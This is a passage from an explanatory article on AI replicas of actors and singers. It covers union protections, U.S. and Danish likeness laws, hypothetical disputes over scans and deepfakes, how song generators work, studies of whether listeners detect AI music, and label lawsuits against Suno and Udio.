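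According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the union also proposed charging producers as much for a synthetic performer, such as Tilly Norwood, as a human in the role would have cost. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". The studios refused, but they agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless they can show that it brings "significant additional value", which nobody defined, compared with both a human and a replica of a real actor. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the delay will put producers off. He may be right about a film with a fixed shooting schedule, but a studio that planned early could allow for the month.

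These rules also apply when a producer combines real faces. Since 2023, anyone who prompts an AI system for a character with one actor's eyes and another's nose has had to bargain with both actors. This protects recognisable features, but no individual actor has grounds to bargain over a character like Norwood, who resembles nobody in particular.

### Laws in California, New York, Washington and Denmark

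The union's agreement binds only the companies that sign it. The table compares the main laws and proposals that apply more widely. The NO FAKES Act row uses the text senators introduced in 2025, and the Danish row uses the government's draft from that year, so later versions may differ in detail.

| Law | Who is protected | What is forbidden | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2602, in force since January 2025 | People who sign contracts for their services | Enforcing a vague clause that lets a replica do work the person would have done in person | A lawyer or union negotiated the replica terms | The clause is unenforceable, but the rest of the contract stands |
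| California AB 1836, in force since January 2025 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | Using a replica in a film, show or recording without the rights holder's consent | News, criticism, satire, documentary and biography | $10,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater |
| New York's contract law, in force since January 2025 | People who sign contracts for their services | Much the same as AB 2602 | Much the same as AB 2602 | The clause is unenforceable |
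| New York Civil Rights Law, living people | Any living person | Using someone's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent | News and most works of art or fiction | A court order to stop, and damages |
| New York Civil Rights Law, dead performers | Performers who lived in New York when they died, for 40 years | Using a replica in a scripted production without the heirs' consent | Satire, commentary, documentary and biography | $2,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater, plus profits |
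| NO FAKES Act, a federal bill | Every individual, including after death | Making or distributing an unauthorised replica | News, criticism, satire, documentary and biography | Damages from $5,000 per work, and removal from platforms |
| Denmark's draft | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing realistic digital imitations without consent | Satire, parody and social criticism | Removal and compensation |

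AB 2602 voids a digital replica clause only if three conditions are all met: the replica replaces work the person would have done, the clause doesn't properly describe the intended uses, and no lawyer or union negotiated the replica terms. Most SAG-AFTRA members on a studio film can't rely on the law, because their union's agreement already deals with replicas. It most helps performers with neither a union contract nor a lawyer, such as the cast of a low-budget online drama. Even they lose its protection if the producer describes the intended uses clearly enough, because the law doesn't stop producers from asking for broad uses.

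AB 1836 would apply to a film like *As Deep as the Grave* if Val Kilmer's estate had not consented and California law governed the dispute. A film about Kilmer's own life would have more freedom under the law's biographical exception, which allows even some fiction, provided viewers aren't misled into thinking they are watching an authentic recording of him.

New York's rules for dead performers date from 2021, and a conspicuous disclaimer could originally protect producers from liability. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that tightened the requirement for the heirs' consent. She also signed a law that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Film trailers are exempt if they use the synthetic performer the same way the film does.

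None of these state laws gives a living star a clear right to stop a digital copy from appearing in somebody else's fictional film. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would fill that gap by creating a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica. Platforms would also have to take down unlicensed copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

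The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026, but it has not become law. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it in the full Senate, but fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator can block a bill when its sponsor asks to pass it by unanimous consent, so the setback doesn't mean that most senators oppose it. Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a House version, as the Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

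Denmark proposed protecting people's likenesses through copyright law. Its government published the draft in July 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, anyone could demand the removal of a realistic imitation of their face, voice or body, and performers would get separate protection for imitations of their performances. A Danish actor wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used the copy to sell something, which is often the hardest part of an American claim. But the right would apply in Denmark, so it would be of limited use against a video an American posts for American viewers.

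### Gal Gadot's six months

Gal Gadot is an example of what a star can get by negotiating. Tangermann reports that before she made *Bitcoin*, her lawyers spent "six months" going through every AI scenario they could think of. Loving quotes her as saying she didn't want AI to have "anything to do with my performance".

Doug Liman is adding the film's lighting by computer, so software will change how Gadot's face looks. To write the clause, her lawyers presumably had to separate her performance, meaning her expressions, movements and voice, from the picture of her performing. That must have been difficult, since a shadow across the eyes can make a friendly look threatening even if her face doesn't move.

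Few actors could repeat that negotiation. Ten hours with a lawyer at $500 an hour would cost $5,000, several times the union's minimum for a day's work, and Gadot's lawyers surely needed more than ten. A little-known actor who asked for six months to consider the contract would lose the part. Someone auditioning for two lines in *Bitcoin* had no realistic chance of getting the producers' right to rework performances removed from the contract.

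In its FAQs, the union says "the short answer is yes" to the question of whether a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. An actor who needs to pay this month's rent will therefore probably sign. Consent is still worth having, because the actor learns about the scan and its purpose in advance and can refuse the next use without giving up a job already done.

A union can still win terms that no ordinary member could get alone. Extras now have the right to give or refuse consent for each new film, a minimum price, and rules on who can open the files. Most actors still can't get a complete ban like Gadot's or ownership like Pitt's, because a studio has little reason to offer either to someone it can easily replace.

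Actors outside the American agreement have to rely on their own unions. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that Equity, the British actors' union, responded to the 2026 deal by saying it would accept nothing less than the "global industry standard on AI protections". This is a bargaining position that British producers may not have agreed to.

### A studio reuses a scan in a sequel

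Suppose a studio scans a star for a spy thriller in late 2026 and keeps the files. The film does well, but the star turns down the sequel. The studio wants to use her digital double for ten minutes of the new film so that it can kill off her character.

The studio already has the scan, so nothing physical prevents it from using the scan again. It owns the first film and probably any copyright in the digital double. Copyright also lets it continue the story and recast the part. If the mesh of the actor's head turns out to have no copyright, the studio loses little, because nobody else has the files.

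Her right of publicity gives her some leverage. She would have a good claim if the studio put her face on toys or used it to sell cars, and a fair one over posters that implied she was in the film. Her claim over the ten minutes in the sequel is less certain, because the sequel is fiction and the First Amendment protects it.

Under the union agreement, the studio needs the actor's consent before it uses her replica in the sequel, and must describe what the replica will do. Her consent to the scan for the first film doesn't cover the second. The studio couldn't rely on the trilogy exception either, since she has no job on the sequel. If the studio used the replica anyway, the union could take the dispute to arbitration. If she agreed, her agent could negotiate up from the day performer rate.

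Universal had a similar dispute over a physical likeness. Crispin Glover didn't return for *Back to the Future Part II* (1989), so the filmmakers dressed another actor in prosthetics based on a mould of Glover's face from the first film. Glover sued, but the case settled, so no court decided whether a studio could reuse a face this way.

If the star had Pitt's contract and the studio really deleted every copy of her scan, it would need to scan her again to get another precise digital head, and she could set her terms before agreeing. Deletion would also prevent misuse of the scan by people who ignore contracts, such as a hacker or a dishonest employee at an effects house, while the union's rules would only entitle her to complain about it.

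The studio could still build a double from footage of the first film. Ten years ago that would have been slow and probably unconvincing, so deleting the scan came close to preventing the studio from copying her. Software has since made it much easier. The 2026 rule on replicas made without a scan now gives her part of the protection that deletion used to, by requiring her consent for the new copy as well.

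Deleting the scan would also prevent her from using it herself later. Keeping the only copy would have protected her from the studio nearly as well and still let her use the scan, provided she could store it safely.

### A stranger generates the star

Someone could also use a video model to make a two-minute film of a star robbing a bank, without any studio involvement, using only publicly available trailers and interviews, and post it online. The Cruise and Pitt clip was a case of this kind.

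Destroying a star's scan doesn't stop someone who can make an AI video of her without it. Copyright doesn't help her much either, because it doesn't cover her face and she doesn't own the films she appears in. If the video copied shots or a famous character, the studios that own them could sue, as Disney and Paramount threatened to do over Seedance. A studio might also leave the video alone because it was good publicity.

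The union agreement doesn't bind him, since he never signed it or hired her. AB 2602 doesn't apply because there is no contract to void, and AB 1836 doesn't apply because she is alive. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid complaint, but it doesn't cover a deepfake of a bank robbery.

That leaves her right of publicity. If he used the film to advertise a product, she would have a strong case in California, where the statute lets her recover at least $750 plus his profits. If he posted it as a joke or as fiction and earned nothing, she might well lose. She would also have to find out who he was and where he lived. Suing the platform instead would be difficult, because federal law protects websites from most claims about what their users post, and courts disagree about whether that protection covers claims over a person's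 likeness.

The NO FAKES Act would improve the star's position considerably, because she could ask the platform to remove the video and wouldn't need a contract with the man who made it or proof that he was selling anything. He could still argue that it was satire, and he might win if it mocked her or her films. A realistic scene with no joke in it would be harder to defend. Quick removal would probably help her more than damages from a man who spent a few dollars making the video.

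## AI-generated songs and the human voice

Pitt based his opinion of AI music on a song he had heard, while his views on AI acting were mostly guesses about performances nobody had made. He called the song "pretty damn good" but repetitive, and not the same as a human voice. No report names the song. In Reality Tea's version of the quote, he first says "hearing her voice", so the song probably had a female-sounding lead, and he may have had a particular singer in mind.

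Pitt thought AI could never recreate the Paris concert where Thom Yorke joined Flea's band for some Marvin Gaye covers. The concert was part of Flea's tour for his solo album *Honora*, and Yorke had also appeared at the London show on 26 May. *Watch Radiohead's Thom Yorke Join Flea In London* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he sang "Traffic Lights", which the two men wrote together, and returned at the end of the main set for Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". MusicRadar's *Thom Yorke joins Flea for ten minute Marvin Gaye jam* adds that he sang the Gaye song in falsetto. The Paris performance was probably similar.

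"Got to Give It Up" is largely one groove, and ten minutes of it may well be more repetitive than the AI song was. Yorke also didn't write it. So in Paris, Pitt probably valued the people playing more than the originality or variety of the music.

### From a typed request to a sung recording

Suno and Udio, the two best-known song generators, let a user type a description such as "slow soul ballad, female singer" and add lyrics. Neither company has published its full design, but researchers have described how similar systems work.

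A three-minute recording at CD quality contains about 7.9 million measurements of the sound wave in each channel, far too many to generate one by one. A neural network called a codec therefore learns to compress sound into a short code and rebuild the sound from it. At 50 steps a second, a typical rate, the song shrinks to 9,000 steps. A second network trains on a very large collection of coded songs and learns to predict each step from the ones before it:

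P(z₁, …, z_T | c) = P(z₁ | c) · P(z₂ | z₁, c) · … · P(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}, c)

Here z₁ is the code for the first step, z_T is the code for the last, and c is the user's description and lyrics. The software picks the first step according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the song, predicts the next one, and repeats until the song is complete. The codec then turns the finished code into sound. Other generators apply diffusion, the noise-removing method behind most video models, to a similar code.

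The network generates the voice by the same process as the drums, without a singer. It produces the sounds that tend to go with the lyrics in the chosen style. This could explain some of the repetition Pitt noticed, because a system that favours likely continuations can easily repeat a pattern from a few bars earlier.

Copying a particular singer usually involves voice conversion, in which a person sings the song and software replaces the tone of their voice with someone else's while keeping the words, pitch and timing. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) used this method to prepare songs for an experiment in *Moral echoes*, recording native Norwegian singers and then swapping in cloned male and female voices. A converted song can mislead people about who is singing, but a person still chose how to phrase each line. No singer makes those choices in a fully generated song,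 which is closer to Pitt's complaint about AI acting.

Cloned voices can be very convincing, at least in speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time.

### Whether listeners can tell

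The most quoted figure comes from a survey published in November 2025 by the French streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. They played three tracks, two of them made by AI, to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to identify which were AI-generated. Academic papers now repeat the number. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), for example, cites it as the proportion of listeners who can't reliably tell the difference.

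Participants in Deezer's test apparently had to get all three tracks right to pass, so someone who tossed a coin for each would fail 87.5% of the time. The 97% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that AI songs fooled people 97% of the time. The test also included only one human track, which can't represent human music. Deezer promotes itself as the service that detects and labels AI songs, so it benefits if people believe listeners can't do this themselves.

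Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. Rather than generating their own AI songs, they took ones that Suno users had posted on Reddit and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs. A fifth pair, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose lyrics say it isn't human, was used to check whether participants were paying attention. The researchers kept data from 308 of the 653 people who logged in.

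When listeners picked one song in a pair as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than chance. For pairs that sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. A close match probably helps because listeners can ignore differences of style and concentrate on the sound. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", all of which were wrong. With those included, listeners identified the AI song only about a third of the time.

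Participants' comments give Pitt some support. Participants mentioned vocals and lyrics most often, and those who concentrated on the voice or on technical flaws did better on the test, as did those who had played an instrument for more than ten years. However, the newest AI songs in the test dated from February 2025, and later generators may have removed some of the clues.

Even trained musicians struggle to tell whether a melody came from a human or AI when there is no voice. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 people with musical training and asked whether each came from a human, AI or both together. Listeners recognised 45.3% of the human melodies, against 33% expected from guessing, and their answers for the other melodies were close to random. All the music was in one composer's style, so the result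 may not apply widely.

Pitt called it "an AI song", but he may have known that before he heard it, so his remark isn't evidence that he can recognize one by listening.

### Whether they value it equally once they know

In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) tested whether labelling music "Human" or "AI" changes how people respond to it. They played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 American adults. Humans had composed four of the clips and software the other four, but the researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had composed them. Participants imagined a story during 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They also rated the stories as less engaging when the clips were labelled AI, at 3.23 on a six-point scale compared with 3.42 for those labelled human. The music's actual origin made no detectable difference.

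The label matters slightly. Software played all of the clips from digital scores, so they also had no performers, whereas Pitt was talking about singing.

Fleckenstein and colleagues told 400 British and American listeners that three songs with vocals were by either a human musician or an AI model. They found no significant difference in how moved people felt, how much they liked the songs or any of six other measures. With a neutral description, the AI label lowered liking by about 4 points out of 100, but the margin of error ranged from a 10-point drop to a 2-point rise, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate dislike of AI. Describing the human musician as someone who exploited and abused aspiring artists lowered liking by 8 points.

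But the experiment removed much of what Pitt said he would miss. The lyrics were in Norwegian, which the listeners didn't understand, and everyone heard the same cloned voices, including those who thought the voices were human. The experiment tested whether people mind being told that a voice is artificial, but couldn't test whether they would have preferred the original singers.

Genre may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which an AI label lowered people's liking for classical pieces but not consistently for electronic music, where they may expect machines. An AI label on a soul singer's music would probably have an effect closer to the one for classical pieces.

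People express stronger views in surveys. Deezer and Ipsos questioned another 9,000 people for their second survey, which Wendel summarised in November in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). Of those surveyed, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement. But 45% would accept that artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, a distinction similar to Pitt's between a tool and a substitute. Many people are also curious, as 61% of streaming users would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once.

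In one survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer, however, found at least one such track in the libraries of nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October. These were different groups of people, and one track among hundreds is easy to miss, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular person was wrong.

### What a blind test leaves out of a concert

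Even if a generator produced a ten-minute "Got to Give It Up" that nobody could distinguish from a recording of Yorke and Flea, Pitt could reasonably prefer to have been at the concert in Paris. A concert audience comes partly to see who is making the sound, which a blind test hides. They watch Yorke decide how long to hold a note and the band respond to him, in a performance that could go wrong and would be different the next night.

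People routinely value things for facts they can't see or hear. Most would rather own a letter in a dead parent's handwriting than a perfect copy, and nobody thinks they are mistaken because they couldn't tell the two apart. A preference for a human voice may likewise be more than sentiment, even if two performances that sound the same are equally good as music. Chang and Jing cite an experiment in which people found identical music better and more moving when they believed a human was performing it.

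*ABBA Voyage* shows that people will pay concert prices without the stars in the room. Since 2022, audiences in London have bought millions of tickets to watch digital versions of the four singers. However, the voices are recordings of ABBA, the members performed the movements for motion capture, and a live band plays on stage, so the show has far more in common with the aged Benjamin Button than with a song generated from a text prompt.

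### Half the uploads, very little of the listening

Deezer is the main source of public figures on AI music. In July 2026, fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) puts the number at 90,000 a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025. By October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks and kept them out of its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

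These songs account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, according to *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026). That may overstate their audience, because Deezer estimated in 2025 that up to 70% of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. If that proportion still held and the 1–3% included those plays, people listening to AI songs would account for less than 1% of all listening on the service.

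The low figure doesn't prove that people dislike AI songs. A new track competes with decades of recorded music, and most new songs by humans also find few listeners. Deezer's refusal to recommend AI tracks reduces their audience further. Some AI acts have found large audiences elsewhere. Wu and Holmes mention The Velvet Sundown, an AI "band" that had over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025.

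Counting AI songs will also get harder as people mix human and AI-generated parts. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* reports that detectors are more than 99% accurate on songs that are entirely human or entirely AI. When the researchers tested mixed songs, a leading detector's score rose with the proportion of AI but was an unreliable measure of it. A song with a real singer and an AI-generated band doesn't fit either label, and Pitt might not object to it.

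### Licences and lawsuits

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Both firms argued that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. Universal and Udio announced a licensed service for 2026 in which users' songs would stay on the platform. In its deal with Warner, Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to stop free users from downloading songs. At the end of 2025, Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and Sony had not settled with Udio.

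Warner said its artists could choose whether anyone used their voices in generated songs, a choice similar to the consent that film actors won from the studios. The choice matters because copyright in a recording doesn't cover the sound of a voice. American law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, so a singer who objects to an imitation has to rely mainly on the right of publicity. In 1988, a federal appeals court let Bette Midler pursue such a claim over a Ford commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her.

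Copyright protects the song itself, apart from any rights in the singer's voice. A jury decided in 2015 that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" had copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and Gaye's family eventually won about $5 million. Someone who used AI to generate a song with too close a groove could face a similar dispute, even if the voice sounded nothing like Gaye's.
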